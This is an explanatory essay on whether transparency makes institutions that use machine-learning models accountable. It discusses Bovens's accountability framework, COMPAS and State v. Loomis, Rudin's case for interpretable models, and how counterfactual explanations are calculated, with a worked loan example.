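# Whether transparent algorithms make AI decision-makers accountable, and the case for counterfactual explanations

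## Transparency, explanation and accountability defined

Lenders, employers, welfare offices and courts use machine-learning models to help them make decisions about people. A model takes in data about a person and returns a score or category, and an official or company acts on it, sometimes without further human judgment. Many people doubt that anyone can hold these decision-makers to account while the reasons behind the scores stay hidden. The usual proposed remedy is transparency, which means making information about a model or a decision available to someone outside the organisation making the decision.

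*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a refused loan. A lender uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will fail to repay. The inputs are income, employment, existing debt and credit history, and the model learned how to weigh them from the records of past borrowers. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. One applicant has a low income, a stable job and two recent defaults. The model's estimate is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the lender refuses the loan.

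Several parties might now want different answers from the lender. The applicant needs to know whether the lender had the facts right, what counted against the application, and where to object. A regulator is less interested in this applicant than in how often the lender rejects people who would have repaid, and whether those mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. A court would need the rule that bound the lender, the lender's actual grounds for its decision, and enough evidence to compare the two.

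### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" is often considered vague. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that many writers on algorithms have since adopted. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum when the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

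In the loan case, the lender is the actor. The forum could be a court, a regulator, a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or the applicant. The model is part of the conduct the lender has to answer for, not an actor or a forum. Bovens had European officials in mind, so a private lender is a somewhat different setting, but the same structure applies.

Bovens divides account-giving into stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum judges the actor, who may face consequences. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies this scheme to public bodies that use AI and labels the phases information, explanation or justification, and consequences. Each phase can occur without the next. If the lender posts a complete technical description of its model on its website, it makes information available, but it addresses nobody in particular and nobody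 can question it. Bovens says that such transparency falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum.

Now suppose the lender also answers the applicant's letter. It explains that two recent defaults and a low income raised the estimate, and that a stable job lowered it a little. The applicant replies that one of the defaults belongs to a stranger with the same name. The lender thanks the applicant but changes nothing, and no outside body has the power to force a change. The applicant has received information and an explanation, but the lender faces no consequences.

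Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences or whether reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens requires them because he thinks they separate being held to account from handing over information at one's own convenience. For him, they need only be possible, so a regulator who goes through the lender's files and finds nothing wrong has still called the lender to account. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and a different body may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot enforce their own findings and depend on a parliament to apply pressure.

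An organisation usually answers to several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A forum also often cannot tell who did what inside an organisation, which is known as the problem of many hands. For example, if the lender bought its model from a software company, the credit officer can blame the vendor, and the vendor can blame the threshold the lender chose.

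People also disagree about who is entitled to an account. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) uses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between agent and forensic accountability. In agent accountability, someone who delegated a task checks on the person who carries it out, as the lender's board checks on its credit department. Forensic accountability is about finding who caused a wrong and who should answer for it. The applicant delegated nothing to the lender, so can appeal only to the forensic sense. A lender may therefore fully satisfy its board without satisfying its applicants at all. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it but which critics have called unaccountable to the people its decisions affect.

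Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, would make this distinction less sharp by treating decision-makers, including some private ones, as agents of the public to varying degrees. The public would then have its own standing to demand disclosure from a lender. A limit that Lechterman identifies applies to both views. Accountability procedures check conduct against standards but cannot supply the standards. If people disagree about whether a lender may consider an applicant's age, hearing the lender's account will not resolve their disagreement.

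### Kinds of transparency

Cofone and Strandburg argue that every disclosure regime involves choices about what to reveal, when, to whom and on what legal basis. They are objecting to a common assumption in debates about transparency, that a decision-maker either discloses its algorithm or keeps it secret.

The "what" may be the whole system or a single decision. Tajouri and colleagues show the difference with SHAP, a method that splits a model's output into a contribution from each input. For a local explanation, which covers one decision, SHAP starts from the model's average output, 0.4 in their example. For the refused applicant, it adds 0.2 for low income and 0.3 for recent defaults, then subtracts 0.1 for the stable job, which gives 0.8. For a global explanation, SHAP averages the size of each input's contribution across many applicants, whether it raised or lowered their scores. In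 the worked example, these averages are 0.55 for recent defaults, 0.35 for income and 0.22 for employment.

An explanation of the whole model and an explanation of one decision can emphasize different factors. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decides a particular application. An applicant who received only the overall weights would misunderstand why they were refused. A regulator has the opposite problem, since one applicant's breakdown reveals very little about how the lender treats everyone else.

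Before a decision, the lender can describe only its system. A notice on the application form that a model will score it, and on what data, may help people decide whether to apply. After the decision, the lender can also account for the individual refusal. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, so advance notice can support it but cannot replace it.

How much a decision-maker needs to disclose also depends on the audience. A general description of a model's purpose and design may be enough for the public when little is at stake. It is not enough for an auditor, someone outside the team that built the model who examines it or its results. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a company can describe its algorithm as fair without revealing whether the training data favoured one group. To reproduce and check the results, auditors need the code, the data and the implementation details.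 Much of that would be useless to the applicant, and the lender would have commercial reasons to keep it from competitors. A decision-maker can therefore be quite open with an auditor while telling the public little, and one that publishes a great deal may still not give an auditor anything to test.

### Where opacity comes from

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends them from models to the whole decision-making process.

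The simplest form of opacity is secrecy, where the lender, or the company that sold it the model, withholds the details to protect a commercial interest. Another is technical illiteracy, since most applicants lack the specialist skill to understand the code even if the lender released all of it. Complexity can prevent even specialists from understanding how a model reaches its results. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Busuioc describes neural networks with hundreds of layers and millions of weights, where even the engineers who built the system cannot identify which parts of the data produced a given result.

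*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts that Burrell separated these sources because each calls for its own remedy. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert witness can make up for an applicant's lack of training, but neither will make a network of millions of weights intelligible. A technique for explaining such a network does not help if the vendor refuses access to it. The sources also combine, so a forum that wins a long fight over trade secrets may obtain a file that nobody can interpret.

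Cobbe and colleagues add less obvious forms of opacity. Staff may not have recorded why they bought the model or how they tested it, because it did not occur to them that anyone would ask. An organisation can also hide information by disclosing too much. A lender that answered the applicant with several thousand pages of logs would be transparent only in a literal sense.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

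One of the two broad ways designers can deal with complexity is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow how it actually works. In a credit example from Tajouri and colleagues, the lender multiplies the number of recent defaults by 0.5, subtracts 0.2 times income and 0.3 times the quality of the credit history, and refuses the application if the total exceeds the threshold. Anyone with the applicant's figures in the lender's units can redo the calculation.

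Alternatively, they can keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs each through the black box, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the black box behaves for people very similar to this applicant, and may be wrong for everyone else. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes another kind of post-hoc explanation, the counterfactual explanation, which states which different inputs would have led to approval.

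In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be equivalent to it, making the original unnecessary. A separate explanation must therefore depart from the model somewhere, though how much that matters in practice is an empirical question. The simplicity of interpretable models removes the opacity that comes from complexity, but much of the opacity that comes from technical illiteracy remains. Górski notes that a person with some training can understand a formula such as a logistic regression, but many borrowers still cannot.

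### Explanation and justification

Both approaches explain how an output came about, but not whether the lender was right to act on it. Tajouri and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations, which describe how a decision was made, from justifications, which offer reasons meant to make the decision acceptable to the person it affects.

One of Górski's illustrations shows how an accurate explanation can fail as a justification. An explanation method might report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards a rejection. Even if that is accurate, it cannot justify the rejection where the law forbids lenders to consider age, and its accuracy would help the applicant in court.

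A decision can also be explained without revealing the process that produced it. Górski observes that people expect a judge to give facts, legal provisions and an argument connecting them, not a report of which neurons fired during deliberation. He wants the same from a bank, whatever its model computed. But a lender could construct a plausible argument afterwards that has no connection to why it made the decision. Public law has a safeguard against this. Brandes (2026) recounts in *Record Sufficiency* that United States courts judge a public agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it produces later. In European Union law, the Court of Justice also treats a failure to give adequate reasons and an unlawful result as separate defects. These rules bind public bodies, and a private lender may face no equivalent.

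The philosophers Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that procedural fairness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on transparency than on what they call justifiability, an algorithm's capacity to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct. Under Bovens's definition, the actor must provide both explanation and justification, so a lender that sent the applicant only the SHAP figures would have met only part of this requirement.

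### Three claims about transparency

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three claims that writers on the subject often run together.

One claim is that transparency is necessary for a forum to hold a decision-maker to account. Busuioc uses the word "necessary", and Bovens calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites. The claim could mean that a forum must be able to follow the model's inner workings, or only that it needs some information about the decision and its results. A single clear case in which a court or regulator called a lender to account while its model stayed closed would refute the first version but not the second.

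By Bovens's definition, making the reasons for a decision visible is not enough to make the decision-maker accountable. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that supporters of his framework regard transparency and explainability as necessary but not sufficient. Policymakers who require only disclosure assume that it will lead to accountability in practice. They are counting on somebody to read what the decision-maker publishes, object to it and obtain a remedy, and whether people do so is an empirical question.

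The most modest claim is that transparency makes accountability more likely. To test it, researchers would compare decisions that differ in little except how much the decision-maker disclosed, and count how often affected people challenged the result, won a new decision or saw a forum impose a penalty. The effect may differ between sending reasons to an applicant, publishing error rates and opening code to an auditor.

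## Busuioc's argument that accountability needs understandable models

Busuioc defends a strong version of the claim that accountability requires transparency. She argues that when a decision could deprive someone of liberty, benefits or health care, the officials who use a model and the forums that review those officials must be able to understand how the model works. She does not think it is enough for a public body to release some information about a decision.

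Her argument concerns mixed decisions, in which a model advises an official and the official decides. She considers these the most common kind in government. A judge who reads a risk score before passing sentence makes a mixed decision, as does a police commander who sends patrols to areas that a model marks as high risk. The official still has to answer for the result, but a full account now has to cover both what led the model to its output and what the official made of it. The argument runs as follows:

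1. A forum can judge a decision only if it knows the reasons for it.
2. When a model advises an official, the reasons lie partly in the model and partly in how the official used its output.
3. A black box hides the model's share of the reasons. It also makes the official's share harder to examine, because an official who cannot assess a score cannot explain why it deserved any weight.
4. For high-stakes decisions, public bodies should therefore use only models that are neither secret nor too complex to understand.

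The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a forum could not get good enough reasons in some other way. To support it, Busuioc examines what goes wrong in each of Bovens's phases of accountability (information, explanation and consequences) when officials rely on a black box.

### Information that officials and forums lack

Some models are opaque because of the way they learn. Busuioc gives the example of a neural network that identifies pictures of cats. Its first layer may respond to edges and diagonal lines, and later layers combine these into larger patterns such as faces. When computer scientists produced images of what the intermediate layers respond to, they got superimposed fragments that make little sense to a person. A forum with full access to such a network would still not have reasons it could understand.

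A much simpler model can be just as inaccessible if a company owns it. In the United States, the trade secrets exemption in the Freedom of Information Act allows federal agencies to refuse requests about outside software built into their systems. Vendors have also cited trade secrets when refusing to take part in independent tests. Busuioc holds the agencies that buy software on these terms partly responsible. They have a duty to give reasons for their decisions, but they cannot pass on reasons that their supplier withholds.

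A published model with meaningful inputs may still have too many inputs for anyone to understand its scores. If thousands of inputs each contribute a little to a score, an official could inspect every weight and still not know why a particular person scored high. Busuioc expects judges and caseworkers in that position to take the score at face value, so they would base decisions partly on evidence that nobody can question.

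### Value choices in the design

Busuioc thinks that an explanation of an algorithm should also cover the choices its designers made. Suppose an employer wants a tool for screening CVs that does not disadvantage women. The designers could make it pass equal numbers of qualified men and women, or they could withhold gender and anything correlated with it. The two methods select different people, and either can be unfair in some circumstances. Busuioc argues that designers who make such choices are making policy, often without the knowledge of the officials who use their tools.

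Her main example is a conflict between definitions of fairness. Suppose a court uses a risk tool on two groups of 100 defendants each, and police later rearrest 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. The tool had labelled 50 people in group A high risk, including 30 of those rearrested, and 20 people in group B, including 12 of those rearrested. The high-risk label was therefore right 60 per cent of the time in both groups, which meets one reasonable definition of fairness.

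Among people whom police did not rearrest, the tool wrongly labelled 20 of 50 in group A as high risk (40 per cent), and 8 of 80 in group B (10 per cent). By this definition, the tool is much harsher on group A. The designers could close the gap only by making the label less reliable for one group than the other, or by missing a larger share of future arrests in one group. No design can equalise all of these measures as long as the groups have different rearrest rates and the tool makes mistakes.

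This conflict lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a risk tool that many American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias because of its error rates, and the vendor defended it by a different standard of fairness. Busuioc objects that computer scientists were debating which standard should apply while courts were already using the tool. She wants officials and the public to settle such questions before an agency adopts a model.

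### Errors that go uncorrected

Forums have trouble imposing consequences without information and explanation, because somebody has to notice a failure before anyone can correct it. Busuioc compares complaints from affected people to fire alarms. A person who does not know what counted against them cannot alert the agency to a mistake, and an official who cannot follow the model is unlikely to catch the mistake either. Laws that require a human to take part in a decision assume that this person can act as a check, and Busuioc thinks a black box makes that check ineffective.

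Busuioc still holds managers responsible for buying tools that allow their staff to give reasons, and caseworkers responsible for the decisions they make when relying on a score. She supports certification, independent testing and impact assessments, but thinks that people in high-stakes cases are also owed the reasons for the decision about them.

Busuioc still does not consider transparency sufficient. Someone also has to design a model that people can understand, explain it to its users and test it in practice.

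Busuioc also lists counterfactual explanations among the explanation methods with serious shortcomings. She says little about why and relies on Rudin, who objects that a lender cannot know which change would be easiest for a particular applicant. One applicant might find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt, and another to find a job that pays $500 more a week. This is a good objection to using counterfactuals as advice on how to get a loan, but a weaker one if the applicant wants to show that the lender made a mistake.

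### State v. Loomis

Busuioc uses a Wisconsin case to show how hard it is to obtain redress. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the dismissed charges at sentencing.

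The judge ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

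The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. A defence expert testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request and said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score.

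The appeal went to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, which Busuioc mistakenly calls a federal court. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court answered three due process arguments from Loomis: that he could not check the accuracy of a secret score, that a score derived from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took account of gender.

No justice agreed that Loomis's rights had been violated. On secrecy, the court noted that he had the same COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, so he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could not find out how Northpointe weighed the answers, because the company treats its method as a trade secret. The parties also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it treated gender as a risk factor, while the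 State said that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court approved the use of gender as an aid to accuracy without deciding who was right.

The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. It cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision, and judges must explain which other factors support the sentence. Every report that includes a score must also carry a set of warnings:

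- Northpointe has withheld how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

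Parts of the record support Busuioc. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers. The court was partly responsible, because it had refused, over Abrahamson's objection, to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool.

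But the court reviewed the sentence without understanding the model. It asked whether the judge had other good grounds, and Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS. The court concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight, and if so, how COMPAS calculated it hardly mattered.

The evidence for that conclusion is rather thin. It comes largely from what the judge said after Loomis challenged the sentence. At sentencing, the judge had named the risk assessment as one reason for ruling out probation. If the score did influence the judge, neither Loomis nor the appeal court could tell by how much, and publishing the COMPAS formula would not have helped them find out.

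### What COMPAS does with its questions

Busuioc writes that COMPAS draws on 137 features and that models with two or three features perform as well. The two-feature model comes from Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). It is a simple linear formula that uses only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and its predictions were nearly equivalent to those of COMPAS.

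Rudin presents the three-feature model, which an algorithm produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS.

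The vendor, equivant, disputes the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, saying that most of the 137 questions assess an offender's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company, also point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the changeable risk factors COMPAS records contribute to its risk score.

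Using the vendor's documentation, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that each of the two reoffending scores combines the defendant's current age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which summarise answers on subjects such as work or past violence. The subscales for each score use 26 questions in total, far fewer than 137 but many more than two or three.

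The company also suspects that Dressel and Farid developed and tested their formula on the same data, which would make it seem more accurate than it is. But a formula with only two inputs has little room for this kind of error. The company does not really deny the near-equal accuracy, since it presents the result as confirmation that COMPAS works. In a later comparison, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a simple statistical model was right 68 per cent of the time on the COMPAS data, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. The Wisconsin justices had seen similar evidence in a 2014 analysis, cited by Abrahamson, in which gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests did as well as COMPAS.

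Secrecy also made it hard to check what the company said about its product. The documentation describes a score that falls by the same amount with each year of age. Rudin and colleagues tested this by looking at the lowest scores people received at each age, which should have formed a straight line but did not. They estimated that the general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50. ProPublica had assumed a straight line in its analysis, so its finding about race may not hold, but only the company could confirm any of this.

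COMPAS is therefore good evidence against secret models but weak evidence against complex ones. Rudin herself concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published the model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Busuioc's objection to complex models depends heavily on Rudin's claim that public bodies would usually lose little by giving them up. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age, income or number of arrests. She reports that complex and simple methods usually perform about equally well on such data.

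Some of Rudin's evidence comes from her own work. When she helped to predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained far more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which is easier with a model people can follow. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her collaborators submitted an interpretable model instead, which won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

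Rudin also offers a theory of why simple models so often do well. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and she calls this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to understand. Agencies therefore have a good reason to look for such a model, but they may not find one.

Her argument about how officials use scores bears more directly on accountability. COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could see the list of inputs would know that seriousness was not included.

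Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1 per cent of answers, more than half of questionnaires with over 130 items will contain an error. Many of those errors would not affect the risk score. But if a score depends on 28 items, about a quarter of scores would still be based on at least one mistyped answer at that error rate.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes to her a version in which the organisation using the black box must prove that no such model exists. She also suggests a milder rule requiring organisations to report how accurately interpretable models perform the same task. She accepts that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from developing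 useful products.

### Where interpretable models cost accuracy

More recent comparisons support Rudin on many datasets but not all. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three black boxes with three interpretable models on seven datasets, using a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. On six of the seven, the best interpretable model came within 0.02 of the best black box or slightly beat it. On the seventh, the best black box scored 0.942 and the best interpretable model 0.878. An agency that handles thousands of cases a year would have to take a gap that large seriously, because additional errors also harm people.

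These results also depend on what counts as interpretable. XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to use features that people can name, was the best interpretable model on most of the datasets. Older and simpler methods sometimes did much worse. On one dataset, a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, scored 0.448, while the best black box scored 0.638. An official can follow a small decision tree by hand, but would probably need an expert's help with XNNTab. An agency may therefore have to give up more accuracy if a forum defines "understandable" more strictly.

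Choosing an interpretable method is not straightforward either. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For tasks that sort cases into categories, no method was consistently best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which would perform best. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took significantly longer to train. These findings would make Rudin's stricter rule hard to enforce, because one interpretable method's poor result is weak evidence that the others would also do poorly, and a vendor selling a black box has no reason to look hard for an alternative.

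The classification tasks that Billa and colleagues tested all had two categories, partly because of the limits of some interpretable methods. Many public decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as which of several kinds of support to offer a family. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), interpretability is hard to achieve for such problems, even with relatively simple models.

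Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters much more for images and sound than for tables. She describes networks that identify a bird by matching its head or feathers to stored examples and are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A user can see which parts matched, though not necessarily why they counted as similar.

Models that work with written material may have no simple substitute, since a three-rule list cannot process a case file. If a benefits office wanted a large language model to summarise files and recommend decisions, Busuioc's rule would probably require it to do without the model or use it only for routine work. Her argument would then have to rest on the claim that people are owed understandable reasons even when providing them makes decisions slower or less accurate. She may well be right, but Rudin's evidence about data in tables does not establish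 that claim.

### How people use algorithmic advice

Busuioc's argument also depends on the claim that a mixed decision is explained partly by how officials respond to the model. Busuioc discusses two ways this response can go wrong. Automation bias is a tendency to rely too much on automated advice, as when drivers follow a navigation system off a cliff. Selective adherence means following the advice when it agrees with one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes, and disregarding it otherwise.

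Busuioc cites a 2019 experiment by the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which members of the public used an algorithm's risk assessment to help predict what defendants would do. Participants followed the assessment selectively, and using it led them to predict higher risk for black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. Participants were also poor at judging how well the algorithm performed.

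In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat report that their earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants also found selective adherence. To test a possible remedy, they designed a follow-up that repeats the experiment but makes some participants, chosen at random, accountable before they decide. Psychologists have found that people who expect to justify a decision tend to make it more carefully.

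These experiments support the claim that a forum needs to examine the official as well as the model. They are weaker evidence about how judges and caseworkers behave, because the participants were members of the public, who lack officials' training and workload. They also do not show that understandable models would solve the problem. A judge could apply Rudin's three rules strictly to black defendants and make exceptions for white ones. To find out whether understanding helps, researchers would have to give officials the same advice from a hidden model and from an understandable one, and compare how the officials used it.

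It is also unclear how much officials should defer to a score. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, members of the public who read short descriptions of defendants predicted reoffending with 64 per cent accuracy when they learned the outcome after each case, and 62 per cent when they did not. COMPAS was 65 per cent accurate. Holsinger and colleagues object that this kind of study overstates how well people predict, because the descriptions contain little except relevant facts. Real case files contain much irrelevant information, and judges rarely learn whether the people they sentence reoffend.

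A forum can learn something about how an official uses a score even if the model stays closed. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk assessment such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, according to a manual quoted by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. An auditor could count how often they do. If staff almost never overrode the score, that would suggest automation bias. If they overrode high scores mainly for white offenders, that would suggest selective adherence.

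## What a counterfactual explanation is and how it is calculated

People can learn something about a model without looking inside it, by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* uses this method to explain individual decisions. Its main example is a message telling a loan applicant that they were refused because their annual income was £30,000. The message adds, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

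A counterfactual explanation generally has this form: "The model returned a score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If their values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, the model would have returned a different score p′." The explanation leaves out the model's weights and the steps of its calculation, so the applicant does not need to understand either.

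The loan sentence goes slightly further than this definition. The lender can work out from the model only that an income of £45,000 would have produced a passing score. The applicant would have got the loan only if the lender followed that score, and in the mixed decisions that concern Busuioc, an official might still have refused.

Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, credits Martens and Provost with first using counterfactual explanations, to find which words someone would have to remove from a web page for a classifier to put it in a different category. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell extended the technique to numbers and categories of any kind.

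### The closest possible world

Many different inputs would have got the applicant the loan, including an income of £10 million. Wachter and colleagues look for the one that differs least from the applicant's actual data, and call it the closest possible world.

The phrase comes from philosophical work on sentences of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the analysis associated with Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which such a sentence is true, roughly, if, among the possible worlds where A holds, B holds in those most similar to ours. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can therefore be true even though matches do not light without oxygen. If the actual room contains oxygen, a world where it does is more similar to ours than one where it does not.

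This analysis needs a measure of similarity. In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment describes the usual view, which gives weights to the different respects in which worlds can be similar, but philosophers disagree about the weights. According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Lewis admitted that this was the weak spot of his theory. Wachter and colleagues suggest one distance formula as a sensible first choice and expect users to adapt it to the case, rather than trying to settle the matter.

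Counterfactual explanations also reverse the direction of Lewis's analysis. He starts with a supposition, such as that a match had been struck, and asks what would have followed. A lender explaining a decision starts with the result the applicant wanted and looks for the nearest supposition that would have led to it.

Another source is Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* recounts, Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if, had it been false, they would not have believed it. Someone who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock fails this test, because they would have believed the same thing an hour later, when it was false.

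Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition. They argue that if a person would not believe p were q false, then q explains the person's belief in p. This can hold even if the belief is silly. In their example, someone considers a person trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would not trust her if she were not a Capricorn, but that is no evidence that Capricorns are trustworthy. In the loan case, the model's score takes the place of the belief. The sentence about £45,000 is true if the model would have passed the applicant at that income, whether or not people who earn more are more likely to repay.

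The method therefore does not need a causal model of the applicant's life. A real pay rise might come with a new job, a new address and a bigger mortgage, but the calculation treats each input as independent. Russell calls this a much looser notion of a counterfactual than the one used in research on causation. The looseness is partly deliberate. Wachter and colleagues point out that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public. They also want applicants to be able to check their data for mistakes, and mistakes are often independent of one another. For example, a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income does not alter their address. The assumption of independence is harder to defend when an applicant uses the explanation as advice on what to change.

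### The calculation

To train a neural network, engineers hold the training data fixed and adjust the network's weights until its outputs fit the data well. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. They look for the altered input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises missing that output, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the actual and altered data. Without the penalty, the best solution would be to change nothing. The distance term favours an income of £45,000 over larger changes that produce the same score.

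The number λ determines how heavily the search penalizes a gap between the model's output and the target. The search solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough.

For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in each variable after dividing it by that variable's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x₁′| / MAD₁ + |x₂ − x₂′| / MAD₂ + …

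A sum of absolute differences like this is called the L1 norm, or Manhattan distance. The MAD measures how much a variable typically varies. Suppose five people earn £20,000, £25,000, £35,000, £45,000 and £90,000. The median income is £35,000, and the incomes differ from it by £15,000, £10,000, £0, £10,000 and £55,000. The MAD is the median of these differences, £10,000. It would still be £10,000 if the richest person earned £900,000, but the standard deviation would be far larger.

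Dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation (MAD) gives little weight to a change if people often differ by that much. It also removes the effect of units, because recording income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds multiplies both the change and the MAD by 1,000.

Software can carry out the search using the same optimisation methods that engineers use to train models. It starts from a random input and repeatedly adjusts that input to reduce the sum. With a complicated model, the search can get stuck at an input that is better than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The applicant never has to look inside the model, but whoever runs the search needs access to it.

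### A worked example

Suppose a lender calculates scores with this formula, in which income and debt are in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.05 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 1.5. An applicant with an income of £30,000, a debt of £4,000 and two years at the same address scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.6 too low. This formula makes the search easy to follow, though it is simple enough to explain without a special method. The MADs are 10 for income, 2 for debt and 3 for years at the address.

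Each of these changes would bring the score to exactly 1.5:

| Altered data | Distance using MADs | Unweighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Income of £35,000 and no debt | 2.5 | 9 |
| Debt of −£2,000 | 3 | 6 |
| No debt and 6 years at the address | 3.3 | 8 |
| 14 years at the address | 4 | 12 |

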